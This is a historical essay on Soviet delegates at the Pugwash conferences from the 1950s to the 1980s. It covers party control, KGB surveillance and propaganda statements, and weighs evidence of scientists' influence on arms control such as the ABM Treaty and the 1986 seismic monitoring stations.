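The reports from the other conferences show more clearly how Topchiev presented his work to his superiors. In August 1957, a month after the first meeting, he told the Academy's Presidium that there had been fierce disagreements about politics, especially between the Americans and the Soviet delegates, but he gave no details. He also assured them that scientists from different social systems could find "a common language" on the vital interests of mankind. The disagreements showed that he had made no concessions, and the prospect of a common language was an argument for sending him again.

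For the third conference, at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958, the Soviet delegates had instructions to get the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East, where US forces had landed in Lebanon that July. They were also to publicize Soviet achievements in science and technology. Topchiev opened by reading out a greeting telegram from Khrushchev. According to his report, the audience applauded, but some Western scientists took the telegram as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the government's position. He claimed his delegation had persuaded them to see it instead as "colorful evidence of the influence Soviet scientists have on governmental practice".

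It is hard to know whether he persuaded anyone, but he had no reason to invent the suspicion, since it reflected badly on the telegram. Some Western participants evidently recognized Soviet control at the time, which counts against the charge that they were all naive.

Topchiev also reported that the Soviet view had prevailed over strong opposition in the wording of the Vienna Declaration. The Soviet delegates may have won changes to the text, but he was claiming as a Soviet success a document that began with Rabinowitch's draft. A Senate investigator who obtained his report in 1961 could have mistaken it for proof that Moscow dominated Pugwash, but Topchiev had reason to overstate Soviet influence because he was protecting his travel budget.

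Topchiev did not attend the fourth conference, at Baden in 1959, but the Soviet delegates who did had orders to insist on a complete and permanent end to testing. They were also told to rebut the "unjustified objections" of the Americans and British, who doubted that controls would work and that inspectors could detect underground and high-altitude explosions. Rotblat later described the Baden discussions as "very heated", with Americans and Soviets blaming each other for the deadlock in the official negotiations. The instructions probably made the arguments worse, because they required the delegates to treat the main technical problem of a test ban as a Western excuse.

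After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants' public statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere". But the Soviet delegation reported arguments with the Americans and accusations from the beginning, and said that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty had repeatedly provoked them. Neither version is neutral, because the public statement had to suit both sides and the Soviet delegates had to show that they had defended the party line against attack.

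The report's complaint that Doty was impossible to work with may have been sincere, but it did not prevent further talks. In 1960 Szilard had to hand over his correspondence with Topchiev to Doty because of poor health, and by March 1961 Doty headed a new Soviet-American study group on disarmament.

Topchiev died in December 1962, and his successors wrote for the same audience. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov led the Soviet group from 1964. A review of Pugwash scholarship published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, mentions a report in which he sought to justify continued government support. Such reports are good evidence of what Soviet scientists thought their superiors wanted to hear but much weaker evidence of what happened at the conferences, so a claim of victory in one of them does not establish the propaganda charge.

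### Permission to travel

Soviet delegates to Pugwash went through a version of the clearance that every Soviet scientist needed to travel abroad. A scientist needed a political and personal reference from his workplace, endorsed by the local party organization. His name then went to a commission on foreign travel under the Central Committee, which consulted the security service. Officials could refuse without giving a reason or fail to answer in time.

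The historians da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov show in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* how many officials had to approve an international appointment. In December 1945 the president of an international union of chemists invited the Soviet Academy to nominate a vice-president. At least four lower levels of the bureaucracy endorsed the nomination before the Central Committee approved Aleksandr Nesmeyanov in July 1946. The minister responsible for the chemical industry had vouched that Nesmeyanov did not know the production secrets of military chemistry. A year later, the authorities accused members of a Soviet medical delegation to the United States of espionage. Procedures then became so slow that permission almost always came after the conference deadline.

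The Soviet astronomers who went to a congress in Zurich in 1948 carried "policy instructions" to oppose any use of the meeting for "reactionary political purposes" and to seek official status for the Russian language. So the written directives for Pugwash do not prove that Moscow regarded it as a special operation. They were more political than the astronomers' instructions, but the Pugwash conferences also dealt with a more political subject.

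Controls loosened after Stalin died in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined one international scientific body after another, but trust still mattered in choosing delegates. In 1960 Robert Brode, who chaired the American national committee of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics, expected Igor Tamm, a Nobel laureate, to become the union's Soviet vice-president. The post went instead to Tamm's former student Dmitry Blokhintsev, a party member who had run important nuclear laboratories. The Academy had also appointed Blokhintsev to replace Tamm on one of the union's commissions. As da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov point out, Soviet officials would have trusted Blokhintsev more, although Tamm was far better known abroad.

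*Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957) is a secret KGB report on Lev Landau, one of the most important theoretical physicists in the Soviet Union, whom the KGB did not trust. Much of its material came from informers and hidden microphones in Landau's circle. The available English translation is unverified. Landau was not a party member, and the secret police had arrested him in the late 1930s. He worked at the institute associated with Kapitsa, whom the Soviet government had prevented in the 1930s from returning to his research in Cambridge.

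According to the KGB, in May 1957 Landau met Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist in Moscow for a conference, and gave him, without permission, a list of Soviet scientists whom the Americans should invite. The list included Landau himself, Tamm, Vitaly Ginzburg and Landau's close collaborator Evgenii Lifshitz. Landau also told Weisskopf, the KGB said, that Tamm had worked on calculations for atomic and hydrogen bombs. The KGB complained that American and other Western institutions were now sending Landau and his associates many personal invitations, and that the list had helped the Americans interfere in the Academy's choice of delegates.

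Inviting someone by name was an ordinary courtesy in the West, but the KGB regarded it as an attempt to take the decision about who attended away from the state. Pugwash also invited people by name, which may help explain why Moscow substituted its own candidates in the same year.

In February 1957 Landau and Lifshitz agreed that the authorities would probably send someone else to a conference in England, and Landau wrote to warn the organizers that many of the people they wanted might not be able to come. In March Lifshitz told him that officials were afraid he would defect. The report also quotes one of the people closest to Landau, who thought it "imprudent" to let him travel because nobody could guarantee his return. It gives these reasons for keeping him at home but records no formal refusal.

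The Soviet state trusted Igor Kurchatov politically more than it trusted Landau, and it let Kurchatov travel even though he knew far more secrets. Kurchatov, the scientific director of the entire Soviet bomb project, accompanied Khrushchev to Britain in 1956 and gave a talk at the main British nuclear research centre. Landau had done secret weapons work, which might make any government hesitate to let him travel, but the KGB had also recorded him calling the Soviet system fascist and praising the Hungarian rebels.

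The report went to Vladimir Kirillin, the head of the Central Committee's science department, who had requested it. After Topchiev's death, Kirillin briefly led the Soviet Pugwash group. Western scientists at Pugwash were therefore meeting people who had passed a political screening, and could infer little about what other Soviet scientists believed even when those people all agreed.

### Choosing for Prague

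Moscow also controlled its allies' participation. In July 1960 František Šorm, the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, received Russell's invitation to the Moscow conference and decided to ignore it. Soviet officials went to the Central Committee of the Czechoslovak party and forced it to overrule him. According to Olšáková, the Soviet officials controlled the consultations from July to November and then dictated which Czechoslovak scientists should attend.

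The Czechoslovaks became active participants, but they wanted to do more than the Soviets allowed. After hosting a conference at Karlovy Vary in 1964, they proposed an Eastern European peace institute and planned to receive Doty, Henry Kissinger and Marshall Shulman of Harvard in Prague the following May. Under Soviet pressure, the Czechoslovak party abandoned the international plans and rejected the visit. The Soviets later agreed to two Pugwash study groups based on Czechoslovak plans, one on European security and one on biological warfare.

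Olšáková does not doubt this control, but she writes that Pugwash itself was not under Soviet control. Strict hierarchies existed only in the Eastern bloc's national groups.

### An American proposal goes up the chain

At Lac Beauport, Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea and found two powerful allies in Moscow, Kurchatov and Efim Slavskii. Slavskii ran the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for nuclear weapons.

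In June 1958 the three men wrote to Khrushchev that a group of Americans from the Quebec conference wanted to come to the Academy in Moscow for unofficial talks, and attached a memorandum on subjects from troop reductions to international trade. They warned about the dangers of the Cold War and argued that closer scientific cooperation and freer movement of scientists could ease tensions. The party Presidium approved the proposal on 17 June and told them to prepare the documents.

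The meeting did not take place that year. Szilard tried again during the crises of 1959 and 1960, and on 31 August 1960 Topchiev told him that the Academy would host the Americans. They met their Soviet counterparts after the Pugwash conference in Moscow, and these talks developed into the study group that Doty headed.

The episode shows that delegates could pass ideas up to the Soviet leadership as well as take orders from it. An idea from an American at a private conference reached the leadership within about three months because the man who had to report on the conference chose to promote it. This does not show that scientists escaped the party's control. The Presidium could easily have said no, and a visit to Moscow by eminent Americans suited a government that advertised peaceful coexistence.

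Topchiev could also limit the circulation of an idea. In September 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a Pugwash paper on deterrence, again through Topchiev. Szilard thought the two powers could live with a stable balance of nuclear threats, while official Soviet policy demanded complete disarmament. Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee in October with a hostile summary, describing part of it as "a cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation". He then advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet press, explaining that an editor would have to add sharp criticism, which might damage relations with a useful member of Pugwash.

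His advice kept Szilard's argument from Soviet readers, but it also spared Szilard a public attack and left the channel open. Khrushchev did not answer the letter.

### Whose views did the delegates express?

Weisskopf, the physicist to whom Landau had given his list, took part in Pugwash. In his 1991 memoirs, he recalled that Soviet delegates always represented their government's position, whereas Western scientists were free to give their own. He still thought the meetings worthwhile because the Soviet participants were close to policymakers.

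Lüscher thinks Weisskopf may have underestimated his Soviet colleagues. He argues that they had to satisfy at least two loyalties, one to the party and state and another to the international community of scientists. They had to sound like concerned scientists at Pugwash and then, in their reports to Moscow, like reliable communists who had won some propaganda for the state. Lüscher says that in these reports they were "speaking bolshevik", the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for using approved language to demonstrate loyalty.

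The two accounts are compatible. Weisskopf was describing what Soviet delegates said at the conferences, and Lüscher gives no example of one openly opposing government policy in a session. Lüscher focuses more on what they wanted and how they used their position. Topchiev's support for Szilard's proposal fits Lüscher's argument, but Topchiev's career also depended on Pugwash, and his official papers cannot show how much of his support came from conviction.

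The evidence of a divided mind is better for Blokhintsev, who kept a private diary. As a Soviet representative he was tactful and dutiful. In his diary he described lying awake in a California hotel, weeping at the thought of what nuclear war would do to people and their cities. In the 1960s he became disillusioned with the Soviet bureaucracy and its record, though not with the socialist ideal. He does not appear as a Pugwash delegate in these accounts, but he was the kind of trusted party scientist Moscow liked to send abroad. A foreign colleague who heard only his official speeches would have missed much of what he thought.

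A government position could also start with a scientist. Lüscher attributes the Soviet halt to testing in March 1958 partly to an initiative by Andrei Sakharov, a nuclear physicist and later a famous dissident. Soviet delegates who praised the halt that year were following the party line, but they were also defending something a colleague had sought. On 30 September, ten days after the Vienna press conference, Khrushchev resumed testing. Russell then had to write to Topchiev to urge another conference, and Topchiev had no power to reverse Khrushchev's decision.

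Delegates were most likely to go beyond their directives in private conversations, over meals or between sessions, but Lüscher found little evidence of what they said there.

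## Did the conferences serve Soviet propaganda?

Within a month of the first Pugwash conference, Soviet leaders had decided to use it in their campaign for a ban on nuclear tests. Over the next ten years Pugwash issued several public statements that suited Soviet policy, and American officials complained about them. There is strong evidence that the Soviet government tried to exploit the conferences, fairly good evidence that it obtained some favourable statements, and only thin evidence about whether those statements affected Western opinion or policy. There is also evidence that American scientists influenced the Soviet leadership.

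### Gromyko's plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed the campaign. In a document that Lüscher quotes, he argued that "the authoritative opinion of scientists has a great influence on public opinion". More and more scientists abroad wanted an end to testing, and an organized international appeal from them would strengthen popular support for a ban. The party could then cite the scientists when it repeated its demand for complete disarmament.

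The Central Committee agreed on 2 August 1957. It ordered the Soviet press to cover Pugwash extensively, Soviet scientists to hold a large conference on banning nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and the Soviet Pugwash participants to promote that conference to their Western colleagues.

By 13 August, on the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a five-page statement calling for an immediate ban. They endorsed the government's June proposal to halt testing without inspections and called Pugwash a positive step. *Izvestiya* and *Pravda* published the statement on consecutive days. On 16 August, Topchiev wrote about the nuclear danger in *Pravda* and Skobel'tsyn summarized the Pugwash conference in *Izvestiya*. Lüscher found the two articles almost identical.

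More than 2,000 scientists and scholars then gathered in Moscow on 6 September. Nikolai Semenov, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, told them that Soviet scientists were happy to share their government's view of atomic weapons and tests. The participants also mentioned the country's recent successful tests of intercontinental missiles in their resolution, which the newspapers printed the next day. Lüscher reads the mention of the tests as an implicit warning in the middle of an appeal for peace.

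The Soviet government had made its test proposal before the scientists met in Nova Scotia, so Pugwash had no part in it. The party used the scientists' authority to support it. Soviet newspapers presented Pugwash as a worldwide association whose views were close to the party's, and left out the differences. In November Eugene Rabinowitch gave American readers an optimistic summary of this coverage in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The coverage looks less encouraging in light of the Central Committee's order for it, which Russian historians published in 2010.

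Topchiev appealed to the same motive in October 1959, when he asked the Central Committee to let the Academy host a conference in Moscow because it would be "politically advantageous for us". Aleksandr Shveitser, an interpreter at many Pugwash conferences, recalled that Soviet leaders never took Cyrus Eaton's offers to mediate between the superpowers very seriously but wanted the propaganda benefit of his goodwill.

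Not every Soviet attempt to use Pugwash for propaganda worked. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch to condemn the flight. He sent copies to the rest of the Continuing Committee and encouraged its members to speak out against American policy. Rabinowitch answered that he and his colleagues were unhappy about the damage to relations and wanted to keep Pugwash going. Lüscher mentions no public protest by the committee.

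### What Pugwash published

The sessions were private, but participants or the Continuing Committee usually issued a statement afterwards. A statement could favour Moscow because Soviet delegates had fought for the wording, or because Western scientists held the same opinion for their own reasons.

The Vienna Declaration of 1958 may have served Soviet propaganda while also expressing the scientists' own views. Topchiev claimed it as a Soviet victory, although it grew out of Rabinowitch's draft. The scientists agreed that nuclear weapons endangered all mankind and used up resources that could go to peaceful nuclear research, which Soviet delegates could sign without difficulty. The Soviet delegates also had orders to obtain an attack on Western action in the Middle East, but neither Lüscher nor Rubinson reports that the declaration contained one. If it did not, Moscow got only general principles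 it could quote.

The Continuing Committee's press release from Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in September 1964 was more specific. It mentioned that one of the working groups had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, which the United States was then proposing for NATO. The force would be a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several allied countries. The Soviet Union objected that it would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. That summer, a delegate at the ENDC, the eighteen-nation disarmament talks in Geneva, had argued that the plan was a serious obstacle to an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

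This was the kind of text Gromyko had hoped for in 1957, with eminent scientists from both blocs on record against a particular American policy. But it doesn't prove that Soviet delegates had manipulated anyone. Bentley Glass, an American who had left the committee shortly before, denied that the Russians had twisted American opinion. He thought the State and Defense Departments were overestimating domestic support for the force.

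The Vietnam War caused the next difficulty. Before the conference in Venice in April 1965, Joseph Rotblat warned Bernard Feld, the physicist who chaired the American group, that the Russians would probably want a public statement on the war. Rotblat had no objection in principle but worried that it would damage Pugwash in the United States. Feld told Rabinowitch afterwards that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" in Venice than he normally would have, because people in Washington were treating the conference as a test. He wanted Soviet participants to consider the political problems that American participants faced at home. He added that the statements caused problems for the Soviet scientists too, so they had presumably not got everything they wanted.

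The Venice participants also watched a film about Pugwash. According to the movement's newsletter, the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences had commissioned the film and presented it to the Continuing Committee (Pugwash, 1965). An Eastern bloc academy evidently thought the movement worth publicizing, but this showing is unlikely to have won many new supporters because the audience already belonged to the movement.

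The conference in Ronneby, Sweden, which Pugwash (1967) announced for 3 to 8 September 1967, led to another dispute. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, complained to Rabinowitch in December that a statement by the Continuing Committee was "one-sided". Kohler understood that the American participants regarded the statement as a piece of "bacon" for their Soviet colleagues to take home. He asked Rabinowitch to give up "this ancillary propaganda exercise".

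Kohler's remark supports the charge that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda, but it weakens the charge that the Americans were naive. If he was right about their attitude, they knew the Soviet delegates needed something to show their government and chose to allow it.

Rubinson describes the Venice and Ronneby statements mainly through the complaints of American officials, who were defending the policy that the scientists criticized. He also finds that Western participants harshly criticized the war in Vietnam. Participants at the later Nice conference called for a complete American withdrawal, which suited Moscow, but by then many Americans wanted that too. In a more even-handed 1968 report for Pugwash, Paul Doty wrote that the United States should end the war and that the Soviet Union should leave Czechoslovakia, which it had just invaded.

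### Thompson and Feld

The longest argument about these statements began with the Karlovy Vary conference. Feld sent its papers to the State Department, as he usually did. On 1 December 1964 Llewellyn Thompson, the department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, replied that the conference had given "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". He said the statement served Soviet propaganda and made the department "extremely dubious" about the whole exercise.

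Herbert Scoville of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made a similar complaint in a letter ten days later. He told Feld that such statements made the conferences less useful because Soviet officials could exploit them. His letter is harder to dismiss as hostility to disarmament, because his agency existed to pursue the sort of agreements that Pugwash wanted.

In private, Feld called Thompson's criticism unfair and detected "an unexpected hostility, if not paranoia". The Cornell chemist Frank Long, another leading member of the American group, conceded that the statement was "rather hard on the American position" but did not think this a serious point. On 31 December Feld asked Thompson to stop seeing Pugwash almost entirely as part of a propaganda contest. The Soviet side might occasionally gain "some small propaganda advantage", he wrote, but the chance to talk to some of the best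 and most influential scientists in Eastern Europe was worth that.

Feld and Thompson could both have been right, because Feld was defending private conversations and Thompson was attacking public statements. Feld had reason to value access to scientists who could reach the Soviet leadership, and Thompson had reason to dislike a press release in which scientists unanimously opposed his government's policy. Neither estimated how much the propaganda achieved. Feld also didn't explain why the conversations required the press releases. If they didn't, Pugwash could have stopped publishing one-sided statements and kept the benefit of the conversations.

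He might have answered that Soviet delegates needed such texts to justify their trips. Topchiev's reports to his superiors support this. But the Soviet government also wanted contact with well-connected Americans, so it might have kept sending delegates even without a favourable statement every year.

Alvin Weinberg, an American nuclear physicist, thought Feld was too quick to dismiss the State Department. On 5 January 1965 he reminded Feld of a conference at which the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". But he was more concerned that if the department lost interest in Pugwash, the Americans would no longer be able to informally try out ideas that it was discussing but had not yet adopted. He wrote that Pugwash was most useful when participants could do this.

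Weinberg's point is a better argument against the statements than Thompson's. Even a press release that persuaded nobody in the West could do harm by making American officials stop listening to the American participants. Thompson came close to confirming this after Venice. On 23 April 1965 he complained that the new statements criticized the United States too much and the Soviet Union not at all. He warned that unless Pugwash dropped the statements or made them more balanced, the government would probably "not look with sympathy upon such meetings".

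Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, gave a similar warning from inside Pugwash. He wrote to Long on 12 September 1967, four days after the Ronneby conference was due to end, that Pugwash could lose "all of its value to everybody" if people came to see it only as a communist front, though he did not claim that it was one. He blamed the Russian habit of using the conferences as a propaganda forum. Muller suggested that the Americans discuss the problem frankly with the Soviet group before the next conference. He also suggested confining political speeches to a plenary session so that the working groups, where he thought the most productive exchanges took place, could concentrate on their prepared papers. Rubinson could not establish whether anyone took Muller's advice.

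### Effects in the West

Lüscher and Rubinson do not trace any change in Western opinion or policy to these statements. Soviet files record what the party hoped to achieve and what its delegates claimed, while the American letters mostly show how a few officials and scientists reacted. To measure the effect, historians would need other evidence, such as opinion surveys, press coverage in several countries, or government papers showing that someone changed position after reading a Pugwash text. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the movement's complex structure among the obstacles to studying Pugwash.

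Pugwash statements reached prominent Americans. In 1962 Senator Jennings Randolph, a Democrat from West Virginia, praised the movement and endorsed that year's statement that "full disarmament is realistic and urgent". Full disarmament was also the Soviet government's slogan, but nothing in Randolph's praise indicates that the statement changed his view.

The *New York Times* praised Pugwash in an editorial on 11 October 1964, a month after Karlovy Vary, saying that its recommendations mattered because policymakers in Washington and Moscow took them seriously. About seven weeks later, Thompson showed that Washington was paying attention to the recommendations but disliked them. NATO never built the multilateral force, but some NATO members, including France, had objections to it, and Rubinson does not credit Pugwash with the outcome.

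The wider public probably heard little from Pugwash. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of research on the movement, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista says that it was hardly a household name when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It had rarely attracted attention in the United States, and when it did, critics were usually accusing it of communism. Lodovica Clavarino, another reviewer, attributes its obscurity partly to its preference for working without publicity. This made it poorly suited to the mass campaign that Gromyko had in mind. Although the Soviet government could tell its own citizens whatever it liked about Pugwash, it could not make Western newspapers cover a closed meeting every year.

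A Pugwash statement could still have affected a few influential people, such as scientific advisers or the editors of serious newspapers. This is harder to rule out than an effect on mass opinion, because they might never have said where they got an idea. Many also met Soviet scientists, read official proposals and followed the same public debate, so even a change of mind soon after a conference would be hard to attribute to its statement.

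### American arguments against missile defence

Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, argues that influence at these meetings ran mostly from West to East, the reverse of what American critics usually assumed. Western scientists had less political power than popular movements did. In the Soviet Union, no independent movement could affect policy, but some senior scientists could, so a Soviet scientist who accepted an American argument might take it straight to decision-makers. Spencer, a sociologist and longtime member of the Canadian Pugwash group, has a reason to think well of its work, but her explanation fits Topchiev's use of his access to Khrushchev.

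Missile defence is the best-known example. In the 1960s both countries were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued against these systems. They said that a determined opponent could defeat any such defence, and that each side would respond to the other's by building more offensive missiles, leaving both countries with a larger arms race and no more protection. They therefore proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems.

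The Americans also had to persuade their Soviet colleagues that it was sensible to remain vulnerable to attack. According to the theory of deterrence, neither side would attack as long as it expected a devastating reply, and an effective defence might remove that expectation. Evangelista notes in his introduction to Evangelista and colleagues that Soviet Pugwash participants did not accept this logic at first, and that the Americans worked hard to convince them. Only a few years earlier, Topchiev had ridiculed Leo Szilard's paper on a stable balance of threats.

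Two of the Soviet scientists were especially important: Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion program, and Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group and was a vice-president of the Academy. Von Hippel says they helped persuade their government to accept the American position and so contributed to the 1972 ABM Treaty.

Both men attended a meeting of Doty's Soviet-American study group in Moscow in December 1967. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* also lists Aleksandr Shchukin, a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the arms industry, as a Soviet member. The observers included Sergei Sokolov, first deputy defence minister, and Anatoly Gryzlov, a colonel general on the General Staff who handled arms control. The Americans included Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor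 and White House consultant. The list does not record what anyone said. But with officials of that rank present, an American argument would not have needed many intermediaries to reach the Soviet military leadership.

In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash with helping to prepare many agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was seeking continued state support, so his list is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence. Spencer knows of no independent proof for most of his claims but considers the evidence on the ABM Treaty abundant.

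It is less certain that the conversations caused the treaty. Von Hippel was reporting events from 25 years earlier, and Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* cites a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff as his source. The US government made limits on missile defence a basis for its negotiations, so Soviet officials also heard the argument through official channels. Their own engineers may have reached the same conclusion because interceptors were difficult and expensive to build.

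*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes only a limited role to the scientists. In a discussion of the study, its author suggested that the talks, if they had any effect, were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about an agreement. The author did not think the talks were necessary for the final treaty, because the bargaining itself might have changed the Soviet position. The arms control researcher Bernd Kubbig (1998) likewise found that Pugwash was historically important as a forum for communication, but that the sources revealed its limitations.

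Even a cautious version of the story is hard to reconcile with the claim that Soviet delegates only delivered propaganda. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov would have had to listen to an argument against existing Soviet policy, accept it and defend it in Moscow. An opponent of the treaty could reply that the Americans had given the Soviet government good advice, since the treaty also restricted American defences. That is an objection to the policy the scientists supported, and if it is correct, the Americans made the mistake themselves and then persuaded the Soviet scientists to share it.

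### Velikhov's committee and the seismic stations

The roles were reversed in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a program, which critics called "Star Wars", to defend the United States against missiles. That spring senior members of the Soviet Academy formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Its chairman, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, had succeeded Artsimovich at the fusion program and Millionshchikov as an Academy vice-president.

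Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists about arms control and to reopen the debate on missile defence. This time Soviet scientists would try, through American scientists, to convince the US government that such defences were a mistake. A senator who shared Thomas Dodd's views would have seen this as exactly what he feared, a committee of eminent Soviet academicians using Americans to change American policy.

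The plan had little effect in Washington. In 1986 a group under Velikhov, the space scientist Roald Sagdeev and the political analyst Andrei Kokoshin published a book in Russian and English, arguing that the Soviet Union could neutralize weapons in space with much cheaper countermeasures. They based their calculations on descriptions in American magazines. Von Hippel, who sympathized with them, judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible".

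The book caused more trouble at home, where angry citizens wrote to demand that the government prosecute the committee for revealing Soviet plans. According to von Hippel, the committee also helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, to announce that his country would rely on countermeasures instead of building its own defences in space. The announcement undermined the American argument that the Soviet Union would deploy such defences first if the United States hesitated. Soviet scientists may therefore have affected the American debate, but only by first influencing a decision in Moscow.

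Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was an attempt to win over world opinion. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, apparently hoping that public pressure would make the United States do the same. Supporters of arms control praised him, but the United States did not join, and von Hippel found the public response far weaker than it had been to the test moratorium of 1958–61. He suggested that people were less frightened because testing had moved underground and no longer produced fallout.

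Verification had long been the main obstacle to a complete test ban. American weapons laboratories claimed that small underground explosions could pass for earthquakes on instruments outside the Soviet Union, and Moscow had resisted intrusive monitoring for years. At a meeting in Copenhagen in September 1985, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that Moscow might now let an outside group set up seismic instruments on Soviet territory.

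Several Western groups were already interested. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev early in 1986 to propose private monitoring stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found it unacceptable. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists then suggested that Cochran try the Academy, and in March a delegation under Sagdeev welcomed the idea at a meeting in Virginia.

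In April von Hippel went with a group of parliamentarians to see Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. They exchanged polite statements over tea, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He then took the group to Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. The two scientists agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

At the workshop the Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. Less than two months later American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. They could measure how well instruments at that distance would detect the small explosions that a future monitoring network would need to detect.

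Von Hippel thought the project probably had a bigger political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it showed that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its own territory. The project showed this before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Spencer likewise writes that the station near Semipalatinsk made the scientists' verification methods credible.

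The project was good publicity for Gorbachev, and the committee undertook it in direct support of his moratorium. But it was unlike the 1957 campaign, in which the party had asked scientists to endorse a test ban without inspections. In 1986 the Soviet government let Americans bring instruments to an area it had kept closed, and gave them data that they could check. This was a real concession on inspections, which had divided the two sides since the 1950s.

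The scientists' part in that concession is difficult to separate from Gorbachev's. He already wanted a test ban, and Velikhov had a personal relationship with him that few scientists had enjoyed with earlier leaders. Velikhov raised the possibility of foreign monitoring himself, perhaps because he knew that Gorbachev was ready for it. The scientists found a practical arrangement after the foreign ministry had rejected Cochran's, but the main source for how this happened is von Hippel, who helped organize the project. The arrangement was also between the Academy and an American organization, and Pugwash did not run it.

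Pugwash had a more direct role in another change of Soviet policy. Anders Boserup, a Danish physicist, and other West Europeans had developed a theory of "non-offensive defence" in Pugwash workshops. They argued that both sides in Europe should first give up the weapons most useful for attack, such as tanks. They presented the idea to Gorbachev's advisers in Moscow in February 1987, and several of them later explained it in a letter to Gorbachev. In late 1988 he decided to remove 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, about half the Soviet total there, and another 5,000 from the western Soviet Union. Von Hippel, who helped write the letter, says only that these contacts "probably helped" to provide the reasoning behind the decision.

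## Did Soviet intelligence use the meetings and exchanges?

The KGB had a man at Pugwash from the first conference in 1957, and he also attended private meetings of the organizers. His documented task was to watch the Soviet delegation. The historians Fabian Lüscher and Carola Sachse, who describe his role, report no case in which he recruited a foreign scientist or obtained a secret.

The exchange programs gave Soviet visitors a better chance than the meetings did to learn something of military use, because visitors could spend months in American laboratories. But an American panel that studied the problem in 1982 concluded that open scientific contact accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was getting from the West.

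### Topchiev's translator

Vladimir Pavlichenko went to Nova Scotia as translator and aide to Aleksandr Topchiev, the head of the Soviet delegation. In his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, Lüscher writes that Pavlichenko was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB, and later calls him an informant. Sachse calls him Topchiev's "KGB man", which suggests an officer, whereas an informant could be an ordinary Academy employee who reported to the KGB when asked.

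The evidence for Pavlichenko's KGB role is less direct than the evidence for the delegation's instructions. Lüscher read the instructions in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, but for Pavlichenko's role he relies on two earlier histories, Lawrence Wittner's study of the disarmament movement and Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996). Lüscher and Sachse both treat the role as established, but neither quotes a report that Pavlichenko sent to the KGB, and their chapters don't show what he told his superiors or what they had asked him to find out.

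They are clearer about his effect on the Soviet scientists. Sachse writes that his constant presence always influenced what they could say during meetings. An interpreter was well placed to watch them, since a delegate with poor English would have had to speak to foreigners through him. To talk more freely, a delegate could go for a walk with a Western colleague he trusted, and Rotblat recalled one such walk. Lüscher counts surveillance, along with the written directives, among the party's means of controlling the group, but finds it hard to judge how well it worked.

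The KGB had reason to worry about what Soviet scientists might give away. It claimed that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had talked to Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist, about Igor Tamm's weapons work.

Pavlichenko, who reported on the Pugwash conferences for the KGB, also helped to publicize the movement in the Soviet Union. He and Vladimir Buzuev wrote some of the first Soviet histories of the conferences, which a Moscow publisher brought out in 1960, 1964 and 1967. The first was titled *Pugwash Is Peace*. Later historians still have to use his work. Lüscher, for example, cites the second book, *Scientists Warn*, for details of Topchiev's career.

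### Inside the Continuing Committee

In June 1960 the Continuing Committee met to prepare for the Moscow conference. Its Western members were mostly worried about Cyrus Eaton, whose publicity was embarrassing the Americans. They wanted to reduce his involvement without offending him. Among other steps, they agreed that Pavlichenko would replace Betty Royon, Eaton's office manager, who had been doing secretarial work for the conferences.

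Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the Soviet members, had no objection to Royon but went along with the majority. The committee gave the job to the KGB's man to get rid of an American industrialist's employee, so the KGB did not have to manoeuvre for it.

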